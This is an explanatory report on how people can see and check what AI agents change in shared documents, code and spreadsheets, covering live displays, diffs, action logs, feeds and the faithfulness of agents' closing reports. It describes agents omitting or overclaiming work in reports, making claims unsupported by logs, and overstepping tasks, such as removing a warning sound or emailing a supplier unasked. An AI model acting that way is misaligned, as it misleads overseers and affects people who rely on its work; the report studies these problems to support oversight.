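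In 86 of the 255 turns (33.73%), the designer worked on the canvas at the same time as the agent. Some designers edited the object the agent was working on or changed one element to show what they wanted. Others completed a step the agent hadn't reached yet, or copied its unfinished work and developed the copy separately. They had been watching the agent beforehand, and Son and colleagues identified six triggers for stepping in.

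| What prompted the designer | What she then did | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| The unfinished work gave her a new idea | Worked alongside the agent | 4.31% |
| She wanted to see or use a result sooner | Worked alongside the agent | 14.51% |
| The work had reached the stage of fine detail | Worked alongside the agent | 9.80% |
| The agent had taken the task in a way she didn't intend | Worked alongside it, instructed it or stopped it | 10.59% |
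| The quality fell below what she would accept | Worked alongside it, instructed it or stopped it | 15.29% |
| She thought of a new task for the agent | Instructed it or stopped it | 15.29% |

Only two of the six triggers involve something going wrong, so better agents may not make live displays unnecessary. For example, a designer may still get an idea from a half-finished page when the agent has made no mistakes.

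The designers' next step depended partly on whether a change was easier to make or to describe, how they expected the agent to respond, and how important their own work was at that moment. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often watched it from beginning to end without stepping in, even when they saw a reason to.

The two studies used different designers and procedures, and nobody did the second study's tasks with CLEO's tracking switched off, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the tracking. Designers plausibly stepped in more freely once the agent stopped reversing their edits, but the 33.73% doesn't measure that effect. The sample was also small, with twelve people over two days. Each person worked alone with an agent they had instructed themselves, so the figures don't show how people would respond to a colleague's agent in their document.

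### Objections to a visible agent

A cursor implies that someone is moving it by hand, which an agent doesn't do. A person's pointer drifts towards a paragraph before she changes it, which warns her colleagues. An agent's cursor may appear only once the tool call is under way, and if it glides across the page to get there, the movement is decorative. The cursor may also lead people to think that the agent is attending only to the text nearby, when it has the whole document in its context.

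Writers still seem to find an agent's imitation of a human cursor useful. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) reports that writers found an agent easier to understand and predict when it had a cursor, and one participant said the cursor made it easier to know where the AI was reviewing. Some also found the agent more like a collaborator. The cursor made the agent easier to understand and predict by showing where it was working, which a coloured margin beside the paragraph could also do.

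*DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) represented agents by their discussions rather than by a body. Several agents discussed a document with each other, and the editor placed a small preview of each discussion beside the relevant passage, showing who was taking part and the current topic. The 20 people in the study sent 46% fewer messages to steer the agents and made 39% more changes to the document than they did with an ordinary side panel. The agents could start discussions themselves only in the version with previews, so these differences can't be attributed to the previews alone.

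One argument for showing an agent as a character rather than as a coloured margin is that people could drag it. Four of the designers who used CLEO wanted to drag its character around the canvas, either away from their own work to make it work elsewhere or next to an object to direct its attention there.

Speed is a harder problem. The radar view showed people moving pipes at the speed of a hand on a mouse. An agent can change a phrase in nine files with one command, and nobody could follow a cursor that visited all nine in a second. Slowing the cursor down would make the display a replay instead of a live view, and the agent would have moved on by the time a colleague saw a mistake. Son and colleagues did not vary the agent's speed, but they suggest that people may simply review the result when an agent finishes a request almost instantly.

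For slower work, they propose showing larger steps, such as a completed section, and letting people who need closer control see each operation. Their designers disagreed about how much detail to show, and some wanted fine detail for work where a mistake would have serious consequences. They also propose that when a person's cursor approaches the object the agent is working on, the agent finish its current operation and pause. This would give the person time to step in, but the proposal is untested, and an agent that paused every time a cursor passed by would be annoying.

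Movement can also be distracting. Writers in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* found that the agent's cursor drew their attention, partly because it made them feel that someone was there and about to act. One participant found it jarring at first but later stopped noticing it. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental load between their two versions, though participants described having more information to process. This doesn't rule out that movement makes it harder for someone to finish a difficult sentence, and an interruption probably disrupts a writer more than a designer who is waiting for the agent anyway. It would be sensible to let each person replace the movement with a still marker.

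A still marker is easy to miss, though. Gutwin, Schneider and colleagues point out in *Chalk Sounds* that a visual display such as the radar view informs only people who can see it and are paying attention. They studied synthesized sound as another channel. In the 1990s, Peepholes users could already ask to hear the noise of typing when an absent colleague came back. An editor could similarly play a sound when an agent starts on the paragraph someone is editing, and otherwise stay silent.

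## How can someone who was away see what an agent changed?

Cursors, status lines and sounds help only people who are there while the agent works. Anyone who comes back later has to start from the changed material, where important changes are easy to miss. In the Canadian town of Canmore, developers and the town's administrative office passed the plan for a housing subdivision back and forth, and in one round the developers added a gate at the main entrance. The gate was a small mark among many other changes, and the key staff didn't notice it. The office approved the plan, and the finished gate became front-page news. The developers insisted they had told a staff member about the gate.

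*A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) uses this case to show what can happen when people lack change awareness. It focuses on what people can learn by inspecting the material itself and leaves aside conversation and email. Three of the four shop owners are in a similar position, because the agent addressed its closing report only to the fourth.

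Checking for changes also has to be easy. In TeamWave Workplace, a groupware system built around virtual rooms, people had to log in, go to a room and look around to see whether anything had changed. They did this too rarely, so their colleagues became reluctant to leave urgent information in the rooms.

### What people ask when they come back

According to Tam and Greenberg, people first want to know, "Is anything different since I last looked at the work?" A system should let them find out with almost no effort. They then ask more specific questions, which Tam and Greenberg sort into six categories by extending the part of Gutwin's framework that deals with the past.

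| Category | What the answer can include |
|---|---|
| Where | The places someone visited, looked at or edited |
| Who | Who was there, who read the material and who changed it |
| What | The actions people carried out |
| How | Every step that led to the result (process history), or only the difference between the old and new states (outcome history) |
| When | The time and order of the changes |
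| Why | The reasoning behind a change, or the impulse that prompted it |

People can ask any of these questions from three points of view. An artifact-based view starts from one object, such as a page. A person-based view starts from a collaborator, and a workspace-based view starts from a place, which may be the whole workspace or one part of it. On the morning after the refund change, each of the shop's owners might begin with a different question:

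| Who is asking | Question | View | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website owner | What did the agent do while I was asleep? | By person | All the session's actions in one list |
| The colleague who answers customers | How does the returns page differ from yesterday's? | By artifact | A comparison of the page's two versions |
| The person who keeps the accounts | Did anything change in the invoice templates? | By workspace | A list of the changes in that folder |
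| The colleague who deals with suppliers | Why did a supplier get an email from us last night? | By person | The request that started the session and the action that sent the email |

A display designed for one view of the changes can be tedious to use for another. The website owner could work out what happened overnight by opening the history of each file, but she would first have to know which files to open. If the agent worked through her account, a person-based view would also have to separate the agent's edits from hers.

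Tam and Greenberg learned this from PastDraw, their own drawing program, which used labels, colours and animated replays to show changes. They felt that something was wrong with it but couldn't identify the problem until the framework helped them see that PastDraw mostly showed what had happened to individual objects. Someone who wanted to know what a colleague had been trying to achieve had to work it out from many small labels. The replay showed the steps in order but not who had made each change, and viewers had to sit through every step, including trivial ones. A replay of the agent's 44 actions would have the same drawback.

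The "who" category includes who has read a change, because colleagues may assume that someone who saw it and didn't object has accepted it. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent, which may open a file only to search it. At the shop, it would be more useful to know whether any of the four people had read the new returns page than whether an agent had opened it.

Tam and Greenberg thought that software could not work out why someone made a change, so people would have to write down their reasons. An agent can write a reason next to every edit with little effort, though that reason may be wrong. Tam and Greenberg also point out that some changes are accidents. If an agent deleted a sentence by mistake, it would have had no reason for the deletion, so it could not record one.

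The framework has not been tested the way the radar view was. Tam and Greenberg derived it from earlier work and their own design experience, and used it to criticise a program they had already found unsatisfactory. It is useful for spotting what a display leaves out, but it doesn't show which omissions matter most to people.

### How a program computes a diff

The usual way to compare two versions of a file is a line diff. A diff program looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It marks the remaining lines in the old version as deleted and the remaining lines in the new version as added.

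Suppose the shop's returns page had five lines and the agent left four:

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns | Returns |
| 2 | We refund orders within 30 days. | We refund orders within 14 days. |
| 3 | You can return faulty goods at any time. | Send the parcel to our warehouse. |
| 4 | Send the parcel to our warehouse. | We pay the postage. |
| 5 | We pay the postage. | |

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. If i or j is zero, L(i, j) is zero. Otherwise, the program compares old line i with new line j:

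- If they are identical, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

Applying this rule row by row gives the following values:

| | New line 1 | New line 2 | New line 3 | New line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old line 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old line 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old line 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Old line 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

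The 3 in the bottom right corner means that three lines can count as unchanged. The program works back from that corner to find them: the postage line, the parcel line and the heading. It then displays the rest as changes:

```
  Returns
- We refund orders within 30 days.
- You can return faulty goods at any time.
+ We refund orders within 14 days.
  Send the parcel to our warehouse.
  We pay the postage.
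```

The colleague who answers customers can now see that the sentence about faulty goods is gone, although nobody asked for its removal. The refund sentence appears twice because the program only checks whether whole lines are identical. Many tools also compare the text within such lines and highlight only the "30" and the "14".

### Why a small change can fill the screen

If the agent had only moved "We pay the postage." from the bottom of the page to just below the heading, the diff would show one deletion and one addition, although every word would still be there. A common subsequence has to keep the lines in order, so it can't include both the moved line and the lines it moved past. If the agent moves a 40-line section past a longer one, the diff marks 80 lines as changed.

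Reformatting can have a larger effect. If the agent slightly shortens the lines of a long policy page, words spill from each line onto the next, and few of the new lines match the old ones. The diff may then show nearly the whole page as deleted and added again, with the new refund period somewhere in the middle. Comparing the versions word by word solves this problem but doesn't help with the moved section.

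Programmers have the same trouble with refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In *RAID*, Brito and Valente (2021) give the example of a developer who moves a five-line function (a named block of code) to another file and changes one of its lines. An ordinary diff marks ten lines, five as deleted and five as added. Their tool, RAID, recognises the move, shows the old and new versions side by side, and marks only the changed line in each.

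Eight developers at one company used RAID for three months in 2020. They created 325 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the shared code), and 84 of these included refactorings. The median number of lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2 for 32 moves, and from 113 to 55 for 44 extractions, in which a developer turns part of a function into a separate function.

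Counting lines doesn't measure how well reviewers understood the changes, and Brito and Valente acknowledge that it is only a stand-in for effort. When Brito checked the refactoring detection software's results by hand, 13.2% of the supposed moves and extractions were wrong. But RAID only adds a button to the ordinary diff and leaves the original lines in place, so reviewers can still see everything when the software makes a mistake. This would be just as useful for an agent's edits, since a tool that hid "moved" text could also hide a small change inside it.

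### What a diff leaves out

Even a well-organised diff compares only two states of the same files. It therefore omits several things the shop's owners might want to know:

- What the agent read, including whether it looked at the supplier's terms.
- What it tried and undid. If the agent deleted the section on gifts at one o'clock and restored it ten minutes later, the morning's diff shows no change there. In Tam and Greenberg's terms, a diff provides outcome history without process history.
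- What a command did elsewhere. One of the eight commands might have installed a program on the computer, and a diff of the repository wouldn't show it. Nor would it show the agent's three actions outside the repository.
- What should have changed but didn't. If an old email template still promises refunds within 30 days, it is identical in both versions, so the diff leaves it out.

To find a missing change, someone needs to know which changes to expect. In programming, the task sometimes determines this. For example, if a developer renames a function, all code that uses the function needs the new name. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) describes RefDistiller, a tool that checks for missing or extra edits when developers refactor by hand. No such rule exists for shortening a refund period. Searching for "30 days" would find the old template, but not a page with the phrase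 "a month to change your mind".

A program can also work out the expected result and compare it with what the agent produced. *DUET* (2026) includes instructions for an AI grader that checks spreadsheet agents' work. The grader calculates the right answer itself where it can, then compares the old and new workbooks cell by cell to check that the agent made the requested changes and no others. This works when the correct result can be calculated, as with a formula, but the shop's owners would have to decide for themselves whether the supplier should have heard about the new refund period.

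### A map of what changed in the code

A structural diff compares two versions by their parts and the connections between them, instead of line by line. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for people who use coding agents. Before designing it, they talked to eight developers, who found it hard to notice unexpected changes elsewhere in a system and to tell whether code an agent had edited repeatedly still worked the way they thought.

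Rasoi draws a map of a codebase and compares it with an earlier map:

1. The coding agent follows a set of rules to write a description of the codebase, including its main parts, the outside services it uses and the data that passes between them.
2. After the agent changes the code, it writes a new description. Parts keep the same identifiers, so that Rasoi can match them.
3. Rasoi compares the two descriptions, counts the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed, and colours them on the map.

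Rasoi's map uses the levels of the C4 model, a common way of drawing software architecture. The context level shows the whole system and the outside services it deals with. Below that are containers, such as a website or a database, then the components inside them, and then the code. In an example from Sahni and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to email customers a confirmation after they fill in a catering request. If the map shows that the login or payment modules have also changed, she can open those parts and find out why.

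To keep the map readable, Rasoi shows only the main modules and explicit relationships. It also relies on the coding agent to describe the code the developer wants to check. If the agent omits a module from both descriptions, the map will not show any change to that module. If the agent describes the same code differently the second time, the map could show a change that never happened. RAID avoids this problem because its detector examines the code itself.

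### What twelve developers did with the map

Twelve people who regularly used coding agents installed Rasoi and worked with it on their own projects for seven days. Seven of them were doctoral students in computer science. Sahni and colleagues asked them about their experience every day, then interviewed and surveyed them at the end.

Several developers used the map to check whether the agent had stayed within the task, and some found that it had not. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The map's legend showed "-1", meaning something had been removed, and the developer discovered that it was a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a large web application into separate modules, but the map showed no new parts even at its most detailed level. The developer therefore suspected a problem before running the code, which turned out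 to be broken.

The second developer noticed the problem because they had asked for new modules and expected to see them. In Neisser's terms, the expectation directed the search. A colleague who had not seen the request might have looked at the same map and concluded that little had happened overnight.

The developers needed the overview most when they didn't yet understand the code well, for example because they had inherited it. One used it after some time away to recall how two parts of a project were connected. Another used it to decide which parts of a collaborator's large pull request to examine closely. People turned to the more detailed levels when they had a specific question, but these didn't always answer it. A physicist wanted to trace how changing one component would affect later calculations, and found the map too general. A software engineer moving a system from one database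 service to another needed to know exactly which functions still used the old one.

The survey used a seven-point scale, and the table counts answers of five or more as agreement.

| Statement about Rasoi | Developers who agreed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| It helped me understand how parts of the code were connected | 11 |
| It helped me understand how a change fitted into the system | 11 |
| I could move smoothly between the overview and the details | 10 |
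| It made me more confident in my own understanding | 10 |
| It was most useful at specific moments | 8 |
| It increased my trust in the coding agent | 2 |

The last result isn't necessarily a failure, because a display that reveals a missing warning sound should make people more careful about that agent. But confidence also differs from understanding, and these are the developers' own judgements.

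The study had no comparison group, and each participant worked on different code. Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of Rasoi from what developers might have gained from ordinary diffs, an agent's summaries or a map without marked changes. For example, the developer whose agent removed the warning sound might also have found the deletion in a line diff. The cases show that people can catch such problems with a map, but not whether they catch more than they would with other tools. The participants were also experienced with coding agents, and some found the four-level model too elaborate for small projects.

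### Spreadsheets and written documents

In a spreadsheet, one action can change hundreds of cells. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first gave eight people a prototype that highlighted every cell an agent had changed. Participants found this overwhelming, and four complained that they could see the new values but not how the agent had calculated them. The next version, PISTA, showed the formula, the cells it used and the cells it filled. This semantic diff, as Sabouri and colleagues call it, lets a reader check one formula even if it changed 500 cells.

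Sixteen people then did one task with PISTA and another with a simpler agent that made its changes and wrote a summary. They completed about the same share of the requirements with each (53% and 50%), but explained PISTA's work in significantly more detail. The semantic diff may explain little of this difference, because PISTA also paused at every step and let people ask questions or try alternatives, and only six of the 16 used the formula display.

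Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part while an agent works, and that better ways of reviewing finished work won't be enough. Their study doesn't settle this, because the simpler agent offered only a summary afterwards, not a good semantic diff of the finished spreadsheet. Taking part is also impossible for someone who is asleep, and impractical for a colleague who doesn't know the agent is running.

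For written documents, Sabouri and colleagues suggest showing what an edit does rhetorically, such as weakening a promise, instead of which characters changed. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, similarly contrasts matching strings of characters with matching passages by meaning. Matching by meaning can identify where a writer removed, replaced or added content.

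Some tools also filter out small edits. Tam and Greenberg describe Flexible Diff, a 1992 program that let people mute differences below a threshold they set. *CoWriter* (2026) has a monitor that alerts a writing agent to a person's edits, whereas the shop's owners need to be alerted to an agent's edits. The monitor reports structural changes, such as reordered sections or renamed headings, but normally ignores single-word swaps and net changes of under 50 characters.

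The same filter would be risky for people checking an agent's work. Replacing "30" with "14" changes what the shop owes its customers, but it swaps only one word and leaves the page the same length. A structural diff wouldn't show the change either, because the page still has the same sections in the same order. The owners need the line diff to see it, even if a lot of reformatted text surrounds it.

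## How does an action log become a feed that people can read?

The action log records what a diff of the shop's files leaves out, including the payment setting, the email to the supplier and everything the agent read. But most people won't read the log until software turns it into an activity feed.

### What an action log holds

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step in the record of an agent's run contains four kinds of information: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, what it actually did, and what the environment returned. The model writes the reasoning and the response, so a log kept by the surrounding software still includes some of the agent's own account of its work. A feed built from the reasoning will repeat any mistakes in that account, so it is safer to build the feed from the actions and their results.

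Seven fields are enough for a basic feed. The table shows them for one of the shop agent's actions.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2:14 a.m. | When did this happen? |
| Agent instance | The website agent, Tuesday night's session | Which agent did it? |
| Requester | The website owner | Who asked for the work? |
| Action | Change a setting | What did the agent do? |
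| Target | The automatic refund limit at the payment provider | What did it affect? |
| Result | Changed from 30 days to 14 | Did it work, and what is different now? |
| Parent step | Apply the new period to payments | What was this part of? |

The parent step is the larger step that an action belongs to. It is the closest thing in the record to a reason for the action, but it doesn't show why the agent treated the payment provider as part of the job.

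### Nested steps and the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out shared names for such records. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data programs produce about their own activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and usually a parent. Connected spans form a tree, which engineers call a distributed trace. If the shop's agent had handed the email templates to a subagent, part of the tree might look like this:

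```
invoke_agent  website agent
  chat
  execute_tool  edit returns page
  invoke_agent  template agent
    chat
    execute_tool  edit order confirmation
    execute_tool  edit refund notice
  execute_tool  change refund setting
```

Here `invoke_agent` starts an agent, `chat` calls the language model, and `execute_tool` calls a tool. A guide by Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent record the handover and that the subagent record its own steps under its own name. Steps without an agent's name appear as "Unknown" in Honeycomb's display. When the steps are named, a feed can collapse all of the subagent's steps into one line.

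The conventions have fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the type of any error. In the spring 2026 version, none of the required or recommended fields for invoking an agent identifies the person who asked for the work. A team that wants to record who asked has to add its own field.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. One version renamed the field for the model's provider, and another started requiring the tool's name in the title of each tool span. Two logs of the same agent made a few months apart may therefore use different names for the same thing.

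### From 44 records to six entries

Suppose that the shop agent made two of its 9 edits to the returns page, four to email templates and three to the website's code. Suppose also that its 8 commands were three text searches and five runs of the website's tests. Software could turn the 44 records into a feed in five steps:

1. Normalise the records. Each tool describes its work in its own way, so the software rewrites every record with the same fields and a small set of verbs, such as "read", "edit" and "send".
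2. Drop routine reads. The 24 reads and three searches go into a folded list, which leaves 17 records.
3. Group the rest by target and purpose. The four template edits become one entry, for example, and the test runs join the code changes they checked.
4. Rank the entries. In this feed, effects outside the repository come first, then text that customers read, then code.
5. Link each entry to its records, so that anyone can open the details.

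| What the agent did | Records |
|---|---|
| Changed the automatic refund limit at the payment provider from 30 days to 14 | 1 |
| Emailed a supplier about the new refund period | 1 |
| Changed the refund period on the help page | 1 |
| Changed the refund period on the returns page and removed the sentence about faulty goods | 2 |
| Changed the refund period in four email templates | 4 |
| Changed the refund check in three code files; the tests failed twice, then passed | 8 |

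A last line, "27 reads and searches", opens the folded list.

Normalising log entries hides differences between tools. A command that replaces a phrase throughout a folder and a change to a single sentence can both appear in the feed as "edit", although the command is much more likely to have changed something by accident.

Dropping reads from the feed hides what the agent consulted, including lookups that failed. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) examined four agents that judged whether warnings about security flaws in code were real. The agents gave between 4% and 14% of their verdicts straight after a failed read or search. Three of the four reported fewer flaws in those cases, so they seem to have treated the failed lookup as evidence against a flaw. This did no harm in Dar's data, because the agents changed their verdicts only on false alarms. But if the shop agent's search for "30 days" had failed,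 it might have concluded that no old templates were left. Failed and empty lookups should stay in the feed, as should reads of sensitive material such as customer records.

Grouping loses the order of events. If the agent changed the payment setting at 2:14 and the returns page at 2:40, the shop spent 26 minutes promising customers refunds that the payment provider would no longer make automatically. The feed shows both changes but not the time between them.

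Ranking hides the items at the bottom, and the order depends on what someone decided to put first. The code changes come last here, although an error in the refund check could affect every order. Taxi's scheduled reports, which Dar also describes, start with whatever would most surprise a competent reviewer. At the shop, that would probably move the deletion of the sentence about faulty goods to the top, since nobody had asked for it.

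Links let readers recover most of these lost details, but only if the log kept the content. OpenTelemetry makes recording the chat history optional, and that history can include the details of earlier tool calls. Without that content, the colleague who deals with suppliers might open the entry about the email and learn only that the agent sent one at 1:50. A team may have good reasons to leave the content out, such as protecting customers' personal data, but it should then keep a copy of outgoing messages elsewhere.

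### Fixed rules or a language model

Software can group records with fixed rules, such as "put all edits in the same folder together". Rules take little compute, give the same result every time, and let anyone check why a record ended up where it did. But they can't group records by an unstated purpose. A rule based on location would separate the help page from the returns page, although both give customers the same information. A language model could group them under "what we promise customers".

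The two approaches also describe changes differently. For the returns page, a rule might produce "2 edits, 1 line added, 2 lines removed". A language model might write "Shortened the refund period to 14 days", which is much easier to read but leaves out the sentence about faulty goods. The rule's entry is less helpful, but a careful reader might see that two lines were removed and wonder what the second one said.

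Dar compares four ways of sorting an agent's steps into categories. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. A decision model picks from a fixed set of answers and gives a probability, without writing any text.

| Method | Cost per step | Steps it can sort | How it sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Low, paid once | All | By similarity |
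| Text patterns | None | Some | By exact wording |
| Decision model | Medium | All | By a written definition |
| Language model that writes text | High | All | By a written definition |

People write text patterns for the actions they expect, so unexpected actions are the most likely to match none. A feed based on these patterns should show unmatched actions under a heading like "Other" instead of omitting them.

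Language models have their own weaknesses. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on using them to analyse software logs, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) warn about cost, privacy, limits on how much text a model can take in, and invented statements that could mislead people during an incident. Length alone can be a serious difficulty. Huo and colleagues point out that the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and most of it is irrelevant to any given failure.

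Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, shorten long logs by summarising them in layers. An agent writes a report on each task from its records, and the system combines these reports into one overview. It also keeps the original records so that a reader can check the claims. The reader was another agent, which used the reports to improve the software around a coding agent. Over ten rounds, the coding agent's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. This suggests that the reports are useful to an agent, but it doesn't show whether people would understand or check them.

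The shop could sensibly use rules to decide which actions must appear in the feed and a language model to write the descriptions. An email to a supplier would then get an entry even if the model rated it unimportant.

### Taxi: an overview of thousands of runs

A feed of six entries works for one night, but a company with thousands of runs can't read a feed for each. Taxi stores runs in a database, divided into steps, and lets people explore them through a taxonomy (a tree of named groups of similar steps) or with SQL, a standard language for querying databases. After a year of nightly sessions, the shop's owners could query for every session in which an agent had emailed a supplier.

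In the simplest version, Taxi groups steps by their embeddings, and a language model names each group from a small sample. In a slower version, a coding agent proposes groups, reads typical and borderline steps from each, splits mixed groups, merges duplicates, and then names the groups. Users can open a group to see how many of its steps happened each day and read the runs those steps came from.

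Dar supports the design with five cases from everyday use and a demonstration on public test data. In one case, a tool kept returning "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded. The agents tried other approaches and often finished the task, so no single run looked broken, but the identical failures formed a visible group. Another group contained steps that exceeded the limits users had set, in runs that otherwise counted as successful. A person reading one run at a time could easily have missed both patterns.

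The demonstration covered 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps by the four agents that judged security warnings. A query found 574 warnings that all four had misjudged, when about 120 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. A text search traced 265 of these to a single code repository, where the test's answers may be partly at fault. Dar also sorted the steps by what the agent was doing and, separately, by what the code was about. Only sorting by subject showed that all four agents did badly on certain kinds of warning, which fits Tam and Greenberg's point that people can't answer every question from one view of the changes.

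The examples show what Taxi's developer and users found, but without a user study, it is unclear whether Taxi helped them find it faster or more reliably than ordinary logs would have. Dar acknowledges that the groups can miss nuances, that an old taxonomy may fit new behaviour badly, and that Taxi needs further work to handle multi-agent systems. The decision model is a recent, experimental addition.

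### What people infer from visible activity

People use feeds to learn about their colleagues as well as the work. In *Awareness 2.0*, Treude and Storey (2010) studied software developers who had both event feeds and dashboards, which summarise the state of a project. They found that developers used feeds for short-term planning and that dashboards became central to setting priorities in critical phases. The dashboards also led to competition. If a dashboard ranked contributors by number of edits, the shop's agent would rank first after one night.

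For *Social Coding in GitHub* (2012), Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues interviewed 24 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code and follow one another's activity. The interviews show what people inferred from that activity, but not how often those inferences were correct.

Interviewees took frequent, recent changes as a sign of a developer's commitment. One admired a developer as "a machine, he just keeps cranking out code". Project owners sometimes gave newcomers who worked this intensively the right to change the code directly, or even handed over the project. Many changes from an agent don't show commitment, because it can do many evenings' worth of a person's work overnight. The number mostly shows that somebody started the agent. Interviewees also took steady changes as a sign that a project was still maintained, but an agent on a schedule can keep updating a project that nobody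 looks after.

These mistakes could affect where people direct their effort. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb propose in *Social Media in Transparent Work Environments* that people use visible activity to decide where to spend their attention and effort. If a feed mixes agents' changes with people's, colleagues may look at whatever the agents changed most often.

To find out who understood a part of the system, one GitHub user checked who had changed the file. This may not work when an agent made the change, because the person whose account it used may never have read the file.

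Interviewees also inferred what a developer was trying to do from the order of the changes. This still works to some extent with agents, since one that edits four templates in a row is clearly updating them. But readers can infer less from the order about how an agent reached a conclusion. In Dar's data, two agents read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one then reported a security flaw and the other dismissed the warning.

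Some heavy users made changes less often or tidied their code because they knew others would see it, and one compared being watched to being on stage. A public feed won't make an agent more careful, because an agent doesn't feel embarrassed, but it might make the person who started the agent more careful.

Dabbish and colleagues found that people used the details of a change to judge whether it would affect their own work. Of the inferences they describe, this one applies best to agents' changes, because it depends on the reader's work, not on who made the change. A colleague who deals with suppliers can act on an entry that names the supplier and the new terms, but he can learn almost nothing from a count of the agent's overnight edits.

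## How much of an agent's work does its own report carry?

The website owner may never open the feed, because she can read the agent's closing report in the morning instead. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that such a report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

People can conclude less from an omission in an agent's closing report than from one in a designed display. If a fixed rule puts every change to a payment setting in the shop's feed and the owner sees none there, she can be fairly sure the agent didn't make one. The agent writes the closing report about its own work without such a rule, and what it includes can vary from one night to the next, so she learns almost nothing if the report doesn't mention the payment provider.

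### Omissions and false claims

An agent can leave something out of its report or state something false. It can also make a claim that may be true but that the log doesn't support, such as "all tests pass" when it never ran the tests.

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that checked a program for security flaws and opened 75 of its 100 files. Its report listed the areas it had covered. The agent never claimed to have read every file, but it didn't mention the 25 it hadn't opened.

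*DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in agents, treats a false report about code as deceptive only if the record shows that the agent knew about a failure, unfinished work or a check it had skipped. If the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, a fault found later counts as an ordinary programming error. A colleague who relies on the report is misinformed in both cases.

### What agents left out of 5,851 sessions

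Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's stated plan, action log and closing report for each session. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working in their own repositories. Its 5,851 sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions come from Claude Code. To make the records comparable, they sorted the planned steps, tool calls and the report's claims into six types: reading, writing, running commands, fetching things from the network, managing tasks or subagents, and other.

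Their first measure is omission:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

The shop's agent mentioned 4 of its 44 actions, so its omission is 1 − 4/44, or 0.91. Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, mean omission was 0.906, which means agents mentioned about one action in eleven on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

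The counting rule accounts for some of the omission. Each claim can match only one action, so "changed the refund period in four email templates" counts as mentioning one edit and omitting three. If a report makes four claims and the agent took 59 actions, the omission rate can't fall below 0.93, however the report is worded.

Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model the report alone and told it to list the types of action the text implied, without adding likely guesses. They then compared the list with the log:

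F1 = 2 × matching entries ÷ (entries in the list + entries in the log)

If a reader of the shop agent's report listed three edits and one command, all four entries would match the log, and F1 would be 8/48, or 0.17. The mean F1 across 5,289 sessions was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The share actually recovered is probably smaller, because a list with no wrong entries reaches an F1 of 0.2 when it covers only 11% of the log. The reader in these sessions was a model, and a developer who knows the project might infer more.

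A sparse report is only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was just 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

### When the agent departs from its plan

The next measure, divergence, shows how far the agent departed from its plan. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which diff programs also use to compare files:

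Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan

Suppose an agent plans to read some files, edit them, run the tests and fetch a web page, but does only the first three, in that order. Its divergence from the plan is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. Mean divergence was 0.357 across the 2,646 sessions that had both a plan and a log. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan.

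The measure compares only types of action, so it misses some departures from the plan. If the agent planned to edit the returns page but edited the supplier list instead, the step would still match.

Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work:

Repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ steps in the report − LCS(report, log) ÷ steps in the report

If the agent in the example reports all four steps, including the fetch that never happened, repair is 4/4 − 3/4, or 0.25. If it reports only the three steps it carried out, repair is zero. A negative value means the report fits the log better than the plan.

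Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose as agents diverged from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), and the reports of agents that had diverged furthest tended to resemble the abandoned plan.

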